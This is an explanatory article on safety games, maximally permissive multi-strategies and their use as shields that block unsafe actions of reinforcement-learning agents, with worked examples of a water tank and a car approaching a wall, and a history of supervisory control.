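# Maximally permissive strategies in safety games and their use as shields in reinforcement learning

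## What are safety games, multi-strategies and shields?

A safety game is a two-player game on a graph. One player, the controller, tries to keep a system out of a set of bad states forever, and the other, the environment, decides everything the controller does not. Computer scientists study these games because a winning strategy for the controller amounts to a control program that is proven to keep the system out of the bad states whatever the environment does. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used safety games in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and, without restrictions, will try dangerous actions as well as useful ones. They use the game's solution to build a shield, a component that runs alongside the learning program and blocks or replaces its actions when they would put safety at risk.

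A controller that can win often has several ways to do so. An engineer who needs one safe program can use any of them, but a learner benefits from having the whole range, because the action that earns the most reward may be one that a cautious program never takes. A multi-strategy describes this range by giving a set of allowed actions instead of a single action.

### States, moves and bad states

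*Games on Graphs*, the textbook by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), illustrates the rules with a token that moves between the states of a system. In each round, the controller picks an action, the environment picks one of the states to which that action can lead, and the token moves there. Both players see everything, and the game never stops. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), defines the game with a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a function T that maps each state s and action a to the non-empty set T(s, a) of possible successors. The path of the token is a play, and the part travelled so far is the history. A winning condition divides the infinite plays into those the controller wins and those it loses.

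(Some authors draw the graph differently. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, give every position an owner, who alone decides where the token goes next. Adding an extra position for each pair of state and action turns the version with T into theirs.)

The environment is everything the controller does not command, such as wind, other aircraft or a failing sensor. Safety games treat it as an opponent, even though it is not deliberately hostile, because a strategy that beats an opponent free to pick any outcome also works when outcomes occur by accident.

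A safety game has a set of bad states, and the controller wins a play if the token never enters one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller opens and closes an inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and none when closed. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, depending on use. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The environment's moves are the actual flows within those bounds.

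The three-second rule is a safety requirement even though it concerns a span of time rather than a single moment. A requirement is a safety requirement if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The drone never hits an obstacle" is an example, because a crash violates it permanently. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, for instance that the drone reaches its destination. No finite record can prove that this requirement has been violated, because the drone might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety requirement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, correctly lists "reach the target within 30 minutes" among the safety properties, since any failure is certain once the 30 minutes have passed.

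A rule about time can be turned into a set of bad states by recording more information in each state. The tank's water level is not enough to determine whether the valve may move, so the state also records how recently the valve last moved. The general method is to write the rule as an automaton, a small machine that reads the play step by step and enters an error state at the first violation, and run it alongside the model of the system. Each state of the game is then a pair of a system state and an automaton state. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues arrive at 602 states. Cano and colleagues give a clear example of why states need enough information. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but deadly if moving fast, so the state must include speed as well as position.

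### The winning region

The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the controller can avoid bad states for ever, whatever the environment does. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are not bad. For example, suppose a tank contains 96 litres and its valve opened one second ago. The tank has not overflowed, and it may not if someone is using water. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, which could let in up to four more litres, and the controller cannot rule out a full tank, so this state is outside W.

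The mistake was opening the valve a second earlier, at 94 litres. Until then the controller was still in W, since it could have left the valve closed. Opening it at 93 litres would have been safe, because three seconds at 2 litres per second bring the level to 99. Alshiekh and colleagues accordingly find that the controller must not open the valve above 93 litres. When the water has run low and the valve is open, it must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds, during which three litres can drain.

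From every state outside W, the environment can force the play into a bad state, and a backward search from the bad states finds all such states. The article in *Communications of the ACM* calls the ones that are not yet bad "dangerous". A controller that starts in W and plays a winning strategy never leaves W, as Bertrand and colleagues show for a wider class of games.

### Strategies, memory and multi-strategies

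A strategy specifies the controller's move after every possible history. It is memoryless if the move depends only on the current state. Finite-memory strategies fall between memoryless strategies and those that depend on the entire history. Bernet and colleagues describe a finite-memory strategy by a finite set of memory values, a rule that updates the value as the token moves, and a rule that determines the next move from the memory value and the current state.

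Cano and colleagues construct a game in which the controller needs memory to win. The environment picks 0 or 1, the token moves through the same corridor in either case, and at the end the controller has to name the number. A memoryless controller can't do this because the current state no longer shows which number was picked. If the corridor has k − 1 cells, a controller that remembers the last k states wins, but one that remembers only k − 1 does not. If the game instead had a separate corridor for each number, a memoryless controller could win, because the state would record the information that the strategy otherwise has to remember. Memoryless strategies suffice for safety once the states are detailed enough to express the requirement as a set of bad states to avoid.

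A multi-strategy gives a non-empty set of allowed actions after each history. An ordinary strategy is the special case in which every set contains exactly one action. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "multi-strategy"; other papers say "non-deterministic strategy", or use "strategy" for both kinds. When the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is free to move, a sensible multi-strategy allows both valve settings. At 95 litres with the valve closed, it allows only one setting.

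In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger and colleagues (2015) say that an ordinary strategy complies with a multi-strategy if it only ever picks actions the multi-strategy allows. A multi-strategy wins a safety game if no play it allows enters a bad state, so every compliant strategy is safe, even one produced by a half-trained neural network. The sets of allowed actions must be non-empty, because otherwise a multi-strategy that forbids every action would count as safe simply because play could not continue.

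Interest in multi-strategies is older than their use with learning agents, and the original reasons were practical. An action may be unavailable for a short while because of a fault, and a controller with alternatives can take another one instead of waiting. Slack also helps with design in stages. An engineer who has secured one requirement can come back later and narrow the choices to meet a second, which is hard if the first design left nothing to narrow. Bouyer and colleagues add that two multi-strategies for different requirements can be combined into one that ideally satisfies both. ("Ideally" is their word. Two non-empty sets of actions may have nothing in common.)

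The usual way to compare how permissive multi-strategies are is due to Bernet and colleagues. The behaviours of a multi-strategy are all the plays, finite or infinite, that can occur when the controller follows it. If the multi-strategy does not win from a starting state, its set of behaviours from that state is defined as empty, so it cannot become more permissive by allowing unsafe plays. One multi-strategy is at least as permissive as another if, from every starting state, its behaviours include all of the other's. Because this definition compares sets rather than numbers, two multi-strategies may each allow a behaviour that the other rules out, in which case neither is more permissive.

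By the definition of behaviours, a multi-strategy that allows every finite beginning of an infinite play also allows the whole play, because it can exclude a play only by forbidding a move at some step. This is not a problem for safety, since every safety violation happens at a particular step. If the controller can win a safety game, there is a winning multi-strategy that allows every behaviour of every other winning multi-strategy. This is called the maximally permissive strategy.

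### From a learning problem to a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward r received after t steps counts as γᵗ·r, for some fixed γ below 1. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. A policy may randomise, giving each action a probability, and in the general form used in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), it may also depend on the whole history.

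The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). Like a game, an MDP has states and actions, but chance replaces the opponent. For each state s and action a, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The agent typically does not know these probabilities and has to learn what actions do by trying them, which can be unsafe. A designer can penalize crashes, but the agent learns about the penalty by crashing, and even a trained agent is not guaranteed to always avoid unsafe actions.

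An MDP becomes a game when one erases the probabilities and keeps only the list of what can happen. The environment may now choose any successor that chance could have produced:

T(s, a) = { s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 }.

The article in *Communications of the ACM* models a delivery drone on a grid, in a wind from the southwest, as a safety game. In one cell next to a building, flying north moves the drone one cell north with probability p, and otherwise the wind carries it diagonally into the building. The game leaves out p and gives the environment two moves, one of which causes a crash. Flying east from that cell can also end in the building. The cell is therefore dangerous, and a controller in W never lets the drone get there, even if the wind rarely blows that hard.

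This translation loses nothing if the goal is absolute safety. A crash takes finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so any crash that the environment could bring about in the game also has a positive probability in the MDP. A policy therefore crashes with probability zero if and only if it is a winning strategy in the game. But the translation ignores how likely each successor is, so one with a chance of one in a billion counts as much as one with a chance of one half. If a sensor might fail at any moment and a failure is fatal, the controller has no winning strategy, even if the sensor is very reliable.

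In return, building the game requires much less knowledge. The designer needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are, and listing too many errs on the side of caution. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise let users of their software replace chance with an adversary if they want worst-case guarantees. The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the address on the parcel, which often makes the game far smaller than the original learning problem.

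### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the set of actions allowed in the current state, and the agent picks one of them. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is not allowed, substitutes one that is. Alshiekh and colleagues, who brought both arrangements to reinforcement learning, call them preemptive and post-posed shielding. When the tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed, a pre-shield offers the agent only "closed", while a post-shield lets the agent choose "open" but keeps the valve shut.

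The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends mostly on how the shield can be connected to the agent. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input, which several common ones do. A post-shield works with nearly any agent, including one already trained without a shield, but someone has to decide which action replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer mention a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Both shields are the same object in the game, since a single winning multi-strategy determines which actions a pre-shield forbids and which a post-shield replaces.

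Safety alone is easy for a shield to guarantee if the initial state lies in W. The shield can take any winning strategy and allow only the action that it prescribes. The tank will never overflow, but the agent will have nothing left to decide. Shields are worth studying because they should also allow as many policies as possible while keeping the agent safe, a requirement that Heck and colleagues state alongside safety.

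## Why does every safety game have a maximally permissive strategy?

Bernet and colleagues say that one multi-strategy subsumes another if it allows every behaviour the other allows. Every safety game that the controller can win has a winning multi-strategy that subsumes all the other winning ones. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because in some pairs neither multi-strategy subsumes the other. The proof is short and also gives a method for computing the strategy.

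### Greatest and maximal

In an order, a greatest element is above every other element, while a maximal element has nothing above it. An order can have several maximal elements and no greatest one. If this were true of shields, an engineer would have to choose which harmless behaviour to give up.

Bernet and colleagues give a small game that shows the problem. The controller makes all the moves, between three positions A, B and C. From A the token can go to B or C, from C only to B, and from B either back to A or round a loop to B itself. The controller loses if the token keeps returning to C forever. One memoryless multi-strategy wins by forbidding only the move from A to C, and another wins by forbidding only the move from B to A. Neither subsumes the other, and neither has room for its missing move, which would complete the circuit from A through C and B back to A. (This is not a safety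 game, since no single visit to C is a violation.)

Authors use "maximally permissive" in both senses. Cano and colleagues, and Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, use it to mean the greatest winning strategy, one that subsumes every winning strategy. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, define it as a valid strategy that no other valid strategy strictly exceeds, and prove that there is only one. The two definitions agree in safety games. Both differ from ranking multi-strategies by a number, such as how many actions they block.

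### Removing the lost states

The construction needs the winning region W, and Bernet and colleagues compute it by elimination. In the notation with T(s, a) for the possible successors of state s under action a, the procedure is:

1. Let X be the set of all states that are not bad.
2. Look for a state s in X where every action is risky, meaning that for each action a at least one state in T(s, a) lies outside X.
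3. Remove s from X and repeat step 2, because the removal may have made actions in other states risky.
4. Stop when no such state is left. The remaining set X is W.

In a state s of W, the maximally permissive strategy allows an action a exactly when every state in T(s, a) lies in W.

A program can compute W and the rule together. In its simplest case, the algorithm of Cano and colleagues starts by listing the actions in each state that cannot cause a violation in the next step. When a state's list is empty, the program removes the actions that can lead to that state from the other lists, which may empty more of them. The lists that remain at the end are the strategy. The program can remove each action in each state only once, so it is fast for the size of the game. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the running time as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions,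 and calls the whole result classical.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is between 0 and 5 cells from a wall and has speed 0, 1 or 2. In each round the controller keeps the speed or changes it by 1, and the car then moves towards the wall by its new speed. If the car moves, the environment may push it one cell further, as a slippery road might. The car crashes if its distance falls below 0.

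We write (d, v) for the state with distance d and speed v. The six distances and three speeds give 18 states. At each distance, the controller has two choices at speed 0, three at speed 1 and two at speed 2, for a total of 42 choices.

The procedure first removes (0,2) and (1,2). From either state the car can slow down only to speed 1, which may still carry it two cells and cause a crash. Staying at speed 2 is worse, so both states are lost. No other states are removed. A car at speed 0 can stay where it is, and a car at speed 1 can stop before it moves again. A car at speed 2 that is at least two cells away can slow to 1 and still stop in the next round. W therefore has 16 states.

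The rule gives the following allowed new speeds:

| Distance | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | lost |

The rule allows 26 of the 42 choices. It blocks speeding up to 2 in (3,1), for example, because the car would not crash immediately but would end the round in (1,2) or (0,2), the two lost states. The rule also blocks speeding up in (4,1). From there the car reaches (2,2), which is not lost, if the environment does not push it, but (1,2) if it does, and the controller cannot choose which happens.

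A simpler shield might block only choices that could cause a crash in the same round. It would allow 30 choices, the 26 above plus speed 2 at distances 3 and 4, whether the car is accelerating to that speed or keeping it. Those four extra choices make it fail. It would let an agent in (3,1) accelerate and arrive in (1,2), where every choice risks a crash, or in (0,2), where every choice causes one. By then, there would be no safe choice left for the shield to allow.

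Looking two rounds ahead would be enough for this car but not for a faster one. With a top speed of 3, the elimination first removes (0,3), (1,3) and (2,3) along with the two states above. It then removes (3,3) and (4,3), because even braking to speed 2 may take the car from there to (1,2). Higher speeds need longer chains of removals. The procedure follows each chain to its end, so nobody has to decide in advance how far ahead to look.

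### Why the rule wins and subsumes every other winning strategy

The proof first has to show that the removed states are lost. When the procedure removes a state, every action there has a possible successor that is either bad or was removed earlier, and the environment can choose that successor. The play then keeps moving to states that were removed earlier, and since there are only finitely many of these, it eventually reaches a bad state. Memory does not help the controller, because the environment can do this whatever action the controller picks.

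The rule wins from every state in W. Each state in W has at least one action whose successors all lie in W, since the procedure would otherwise have removed that state, so the rule always allows at least one action there. Every allowed action keeps the token in W whatever the environment does, and W contains no bad states.

The rule also subsumes every other winning multi-strategy. Let τ be a winning multi-strategy with any amount of memory. If τ ever allowed an action with a possible successor outside W, the environment could choose that successor and force a bad state from there, whatever τ allowed afterwards. Then τ would allow a losing play, so it would not be winning. At every point τ can reach, it therefore allows only actions that the rule also allows, so every behaviour of τ is a behaviour of the rule. Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that a game with such a greatest strategy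 is essentially a safety game.

A memoryless rule can subsume strategies that use memory. For example, a strategy that lets the car drive at speed 2 at most once needs memory to record whether it has already done so, but each of its plays is also possible under the table above. Memory only lets a strategy forbid an action at some times and not at others. Ehlers and colleagues use this to show that the greatest strategy in their setting needs only the current state. If it allowed an action after one history and forbade it after another that ends in the same state, what can happen next would be the same in both cases. Either the permission would then be a mistake or the prohibition would be unnecessary.

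### Why mixing winning strategies does no harm

Ehlers and colleagues instead prove existence by combining all valid strategies into one, which allows an action if at least one of the originals allows it. This proof makes it clearer what is special about safety, although combining the strategies requires some care.

Suppose a cautious strategy for the car never goes faster than 1. Its own plays never reach speed 2, so it might prescribe anything there, including staying at speed 2. A bolder strategy accelerates to 2 at distance 5 and slows to 1 in the next round. Both are safe from (5,1). But if the controller may follow either strategy at each step, it can accelerate to (3,2) as the bold one prescribes and then keep its speed as the cautious one prescribes, which leads to a lost state.

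The remedy is to count a strategy's permissions only after histories that the strategy could have produced on its own. The cautious strategy's permissions at speed 2 then no longer count. With this restriction, every finite history of the combination is also a history of one of the original strategies, because whichever strategy permitted the last step could also have produced everything before it. If the combination could reach a bad state, one of the original strategies could reach it too, and so would not be safe.

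The argument works even for infinitely many strategies, because every safety violation occurs within a finite history. The argument fails in the game with positions A, B and C. For every number n, the controller can win that game by going round the circuit n times and then staying at B. Combining all these strategies allows the token to go round forever. No winning strategy allows that infinite play, although each finite part of it is allowed by some winning strategy.

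### What is unique about it

The greatest strategy allows a unique set of behaviours, but it can be written down in several ways. Wen and colleagues call two strategies equivalent if they produce the same plays. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a system in which an event c₁ can occur and, after it, an event c₂ that the requirement forbids. One controller disables c₂ only after c₁ has occurred, and another disables it from the start. Both produce the same behaviour because c₂ cannot occur before c₁. Similarly, it does not matter what a strategy prescribes in lost states, because a winning play never enters them.

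Differences between equivalent strategies can still matter to a learning agent. Plays are sequences of states, so if two actions have the same possible successors, forbidding one removes no play. But one action may use more fuel than the other, and if the agent's reward penalizes fuel use, forbidding the more efficient action can lower the reward it can earn. The rule based on W allows both because it checks each action separately. In any state of W, it allows every action that some winning strategy could allow there.

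### Requirements that look back in time

The proof assumes that the requirement is given as a set of bad states. A designer can put a requirement that depends on the past into this form, without losing permissiveness, by pairing the system with a deterministic automaton. Because the system's history determines the automaton's state, each play of the original system corresponds to exactly one play of the paired system. Any multi-strategy for one is therefore also a multi-strategy for the other, and the greatest multi-strategy is the same in both. Ehlers and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the controllers they study.

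The running example is a coffee machine with two states, idle and busy. While busy, it can grind and brew any number of times before it pours. The requirement permits two recipes, one with one round of grinding and two of brewing, the other with two of grinding and three of brewing. After one round of grinding, the maximally permissive controller allows both grinding and brewing, because either recipe is still possible. After two rounds, it allows only brewing. The machine is busy in both cases, so its state alone doesn't determine which actions the controller should allow. The automaton counts the rounds, and once its count is part of the state, the controller needs no other memory.

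Different pairings can lead to the same strategy but require very different amounts of computation. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and further rates of change, where a limit of order k depends on the last k + 1 positions of a vehicle. They prove that the state needs only k positions, rather than the k + 1 used in the obvious construction, because the next action will produce the newest position and the algorithm can check each possibility for it directly. In one of their benchmarks, this cut the computing time from 39.7 seconds to 1.92 seconds for the same maximally permissive shield.

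### Origins in supervisory control

Control engineers were already looking for the least restrictive controller in the 1980s. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for factories, communication networks and other systems that change through separate events. Their controller, the supervisor, can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. As Ehlers and colleagues point out, it cannot make events happen. After each sequence of events, the supervisor specifies which events may come next, so it is a multi-strategy.

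This division of labour explains why permissiveness was central to the field so early. If safety were the only aim, a supervisor could disable every event that can be disabled, and if even that were unsafe, no supervisor would be safe. But such a supervisor may bring the factory to a halt. The goal in supervisory control is therefore to find the most permissive safe supervisor, usually with the condition that the system can always still complete its task.

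In Ramadge and Wonham, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, the question of whether a supervisor exists becomes a question about sets of event sequences. Let L be the set of all sequences that are physically possible, and K the set of acceptable ones. A set is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. More exactly, if a sequence is the beginning of some member of the set, and an uncontrollable event can follow it in L, then the extended sequence must also be the beginning of some member. With K̄ for the set of all beginnings of members of K, and Σᵤ for the set of uncontrollable events, K is controllable if

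K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If K is not controllable, the supervisor must use a smaller controllable set inside it. Any union of controllable sets is controllable, so the union of all controllable subsets of K is the largest one. Ramadge and Wonham call this the "minimally restrictive" solution in their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. Wonham and Ramadge (1984) had already shown how to compute it when finite automata describe the sets, in *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*. The computation starts with K and shrinks it round by round until nothing changes. According to the survey, this takes at most mn rounds if the automata for L and K have m and n states.

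For a pure safety requirement, the largest controllable set corresponds to the finite behaviours of the maximally permissive strategy. K corresponds to the plays that avoid bad states, and an uncontrollable event that leads out of the set is like an environment move that takes the token out of X. Taking the union of controllable sets corresponds to combining winning strategies.

One difference between the two theories is that a supervisor may disable every event it controls and wait for an uncontrollable one, whereas a multi-strategy in a game must always allow an action. Ehlers and colleagues handle this difference by building a game in which the controller offers the system one controllable event or chooses a special move that offers none. The environment then carries out the offered event or any uncontrollable one. They prove that the maximally permissive supervisor and the maximally permissive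 strategy in this game can be translated into each other. Their comparison also explains why the goal in the second field, reactive synthesis, which derives programs from logical specifications, is usually to find any winning strategy rather than the greatest one. Specifications in this field often include liveness, in which case a greatest strategy may not exist.

The 1989 survey gives an example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door works in one direction and for only one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. The most permissive solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the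 mouse use only the rooms from which it can get back. The joint model of the animals has 25 states, but a supervisor with two states can carry out this policy.

The condition about returning has a greatest solution even though it is not a safety requirement. It requires only that the animals can always go back, not that they ever do, so it concerns the whole set of plays the supervisor allows rather than each play by itself. Combining two supervisors that keep a return possible gives another that does. Ramadge and Wonham warn, however, that a single best solution is far from guaranteed in supervisory control, and that it may not exist when the model includes communication delays or simultaneous events.

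## How does that strategy become a shield, and what does the shield guarantee?

The maximally permissive strategy lists the allowed actions for every winning state of a game. To turn it into a shield, an engineer needs a game that matches the agent's surroundings and a way to track the game's current state while the agent acts. Alshiekh and colleagues show how to get both.

### From a requirement to a running shield

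The construction takes two automata as input. One expresses the safety requirement, and the other, called the abstraction, describes how the environment can behave. At each step, both automata read the agent's action and a label, which describes the part of the environment's state that matters for safety, such as the tank's water level.

The abstraction must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce, and it may accept others. It can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

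Building the shield then takes four steps:

1. Pair the two automata. A game state g consists of a state of the requirement and a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks a label l, the controller picks an action a, and both automata move. Call the resulting game state δ(g, l, a).
2. Mark the bad states. A pair is bad if the requirement is in its error state while the abstraction still accepts what has happened.
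3. Compute the winning region W by elimination.
4. In state g, after label l, allow the actions { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

The last step is the rule from the previous section, except that the environment moves first in each round, so each action has only one successor to check. The remaining uncertainty is about future labels, and W already accounts for all of them.

While the agent runs, the shield stores the current game state. It reads the label, looks up the allowed actions, and moves to the next game state after the agent acts. The construction doesn't use the agent's rewards or inner workings, so the same shield works whether the agent uses a lookup table or a neural network.

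The second step means that the controller wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the controller only has to handle environments that fit the abstraction. For example, if a broken valve lets in 5 litres per second, which the abstraction rules out, the game enters a state in which every action counts as winning, and the shield stops blocking actions. The guarantee therefore holds only as long as the abstraction is correct.

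### Pre-shield, post-shield and the replacement action

Pre-shields and post-shields both use the set from step 4. A post-shield replaces any action outside the set with some action a′ from it.

A post-shield is easy to turn into a pre-shield, as Heck and colleagues point out, because the allowed actions are those the post-shield leaves unchanged. The reverse also requires choosing the replacement action a′, because the maximally permissive strategy determines only when a post-shield must step in. Alshiekh and colleagues call a′ "arbitrary but fixed". Any action the strategy allows is a safe choice because it keeps the play in W.

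The agent's behaviour does depend on how the shield handles a blocked action. Take the car from the previous section at distance 4 and speed 1, where the allowed new speeds are 0 and 1, so acceleration is blocked. Suppose the unshielded agent stops with probability 30%, keeps its speed with probability 50% and accelerates with probability 20%. Heck and colleagues remove the blocked action and scale up the other probabilities, which gives 37.5% for stopping and 62.5% for keeping the speed. A post-shield that always replaces acceleration with stopping gives 50% each, and one that replaces it with keeping the speed gives 30% and 70%.

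Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent influence the replacement. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first one that is allowed. The shield picks an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. While the agent is still learning, they allow the shield to choose its replacement at random, provided the probabilities don't change over time. The shield and the environment then together form an ordinary MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge.

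A replacement can also have lasting effects. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which introduced shields for systems in general, studies shields that may deviate from a system's output for at most k steps after an error. For some requirements, no finite k is enough. In one example, a system wrongly switches on two outputs at the start and the shield has to suppress one of them. If the system carries on as if its own output had taken effect, the shield may have to keep correcting it forever, even though the system made only one mistake.

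### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

Heck and colleagues treat a shield as a function that turns one policy into another. At each step the shield receives the history and the agent's choice, which may be a probability for each action, and it returns the choice that takes effect. Let Sh(π) be the policy that results when an agent follows π under the shield. A policy is safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some threshold ν. The two guarantees are:

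- **Strong safety:** Sh(π) is safe for every policy π.
- **Strong permissiveness:** Sh(π) = π for every safe policy π.

Strong permissiveness alone is as easy to achieve as safety alone, since a shield that never intervenes is strongly permissive. A shield that is both safe and strongly permissive leaves a policy unchanged exactly when that policy is safe.

If ν = 0 and the initial state is in W, the shield based on W has both properties. Heck and colleagues credit this result to Alshiekh and colleagues. The following proof is for an MDP with finitely many states and actions.

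Strong safety holds because the shield lets through only actions that the maximally permissive strategy allows, and that strategy wins from every state in W.

For strong permissiveness, suppose π is safe but the shield changes its choice after some history that π can produce. Take a shortest such history h, ending in state s. The shield has not intervened before, so π produces h with some probability p > 0. After h, π gives some blocked action a a probability q > 0. The shield blocks a because it has a possible successor s′ outside W, which follows with probability r = P(s, a, s′) > 0. From s′, the environment in the game can force a bad state, so in the MDP π reaches one from there with some probability v > 0. The policy π therefore reaches a bad state with probability at least

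p · q · r · v > 0,

which contradicts the assumption that it is safe.

The equation Sh(π) = π should cover only histories that π can produce, because a safe policy may prescribe a blocked action after a history that it never produces. For example, the cautious driver in the previous section never reaches speed 2, but its instruction for speed 2 may be to stay there. The shield changes this instruction without changing anything the car does.

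The proof works because it needs only one history. If an action carries any risk after h, no choice the policy makes after other histories can bring the total risk back to zero. A shield can therefore check each action separately. With a positive threshold, a policy can offset risk after one history by taking safer actions after another. Heck and colleagues prove that in some MDPs, no shield for such a threshold has both properties.

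### When is an intervention necessary?

Alshiekh and colleagues say that their shield has "minimum interference", meaning that it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety. To prove this, they construct an MDP for every blocked action. The MDP fits the abstraction of the environment and everything observed so far, but taking the action in it leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield has to block the action because the real environment could be that MDP.

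The abstraction may allow for worse behaviour than the real environment ever produces. Suppose the household with the hot-water tank always uses at least half a litre per second, but the abstraction allows for no use at all. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then be safe, since the level could reach at most 98.5 litres before the valve may close again, but the shield still blocks it. The shield can therefore interfere with an agent that would never cause an overflow in this house, and strong permissiveness holds only for policies that are safe in the model.

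The same limit applies when an engineer divides a continuous system into a grid of cells. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) notes that its shields are maximally permissive for the grid but not necessarily for the system itself. A finer grid can allow more actions, but the computation takes longer.

In the thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano defines minimal interference by comparing shields with one another. A shield's interference set for a given agent contains every history after which the shield would change an action that the agent might take. A safe shield is minimally interfering if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other safe shield. Cano proves that there is at most one minimally interfering pre-shield, and that any two minimally interfering post-shields intervene in the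 same situations, though they may choose different replacement actions. If the controller can win the safety game, the maximally permissive strategy provides a minimally interfering pre-shield. It also provides a minimally interfering post-shield when combined with any winning strategy that supplies the replacement actions.

This definition covers both safe and unsafe agents, whereas strong permissiveness concerns only safe policies. The difference matters little in a safety game, because a shield that checks single actions has no way to distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one. If a safe policy could have taken the proposed action at that point, the shield must allow it in either case.

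Cano also corrects a 2017 definition, which counted an intervention as unnecessary if the play would not have violated the requirement without it. For example, the car at distance 4 and speed 1 can accelerate without harm if the road does not push it, so blocking the acceleration in that play would count as unnecessary. No safe shield could pass this test, because a shield must act before the road's move is known. Cano's definition compares a shield only with other safe shields, which face the same uncertainty.

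Corsi and colleagues instead count an intervention as necessary if, without it, a disturbance could push the system out of the shield's domain, the set of states for which the shield is defined. They conclude that every minimally intervening shield leaves an action unchanged exactly when the maximally permissive strategy allows it. This holds only if the domain is as large as possible. A shield for the car defined only for speeds 0 and 1 would also meet this criterion, because accelerating to speed 2 would take the car out of the shield's domain. But it would forbid speed 2 even at distance 5, where speed 2 is safe.

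### Least interference does not mean fewest interventions

All these definitions concern single steps. They do not imply that the shield intervenes as rarely as possible over a whole run, or that its corrections are small.

The car shows why. Suppose it starts at distance 5 with speed 1, the road never pushes it, and the agent always asks for the highest speed it can reach in one round. The shield allows the first acceleration, which takes the car to distance 3 with speed 2. In the second round it must slow the car to speed 1, which leaves it at distance 2. In the third round the agent asks for speed 2 again, and the shield can replace this with 1 or 0:

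| Round | Replacement in round 3 is speed 1 | Replacement in round 3 is speed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no intervention | no intervention |
| 2 | intervention | intervention |
| 3 | intervention | intervention |
| 4 | intervention | no intervention |
| 5 | intervention | intervention |
| 6 | intervention | intervention |

Speed 1 is a smaller correction than stopping, but it leads to five interventions instead of four, because stopping leaves the car enough room for the shield to allow the agent's next action. Both shields interfere minimally, since each intervenes only when necessary. A shield that blocks a harmless action early can block fewer actions in total than the maximally permissive one.

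Corsi and colleagues choose the allowed action closest to the agent's in Euclidean distance. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee good long-run performance, and they call choosing the best replacement an open problem.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, measured how much the replacement matters. Their simulated cruise control has to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. They trained an agent without a shield, added a shield afterwards, and compared four ways of replacing blocked actions:

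| Replacement rule | Interventions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random allowed action | 13.50 | 11,371 |
| Optimised for few interventions | 11.43 | 11,791 |
| Optimised for low cost | 17.43 | 10,768 |
| Allowed action the agent rates highest | 14.55 | 11,493 |

The set of allowed actions was the same in every row, yet the highest number of interventions was about 50% above the lowest. The rule with the fewest interventions also had the highest cost, so fewer interventions did not mean better driving. (The researchers estimated the game from simulations, so their shield is safe with high statistical confidence rather than with certainty.)

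Some authors use "minimal intervention" to describe the choice of replacement action itself. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a safety monitor for robots that work alongside people. It ranks the monitor's possible actions by severity and gives a machine-checked proof that the monitor always picks the least severe action its safety policy permits, which is also a guarantee about each step separately.

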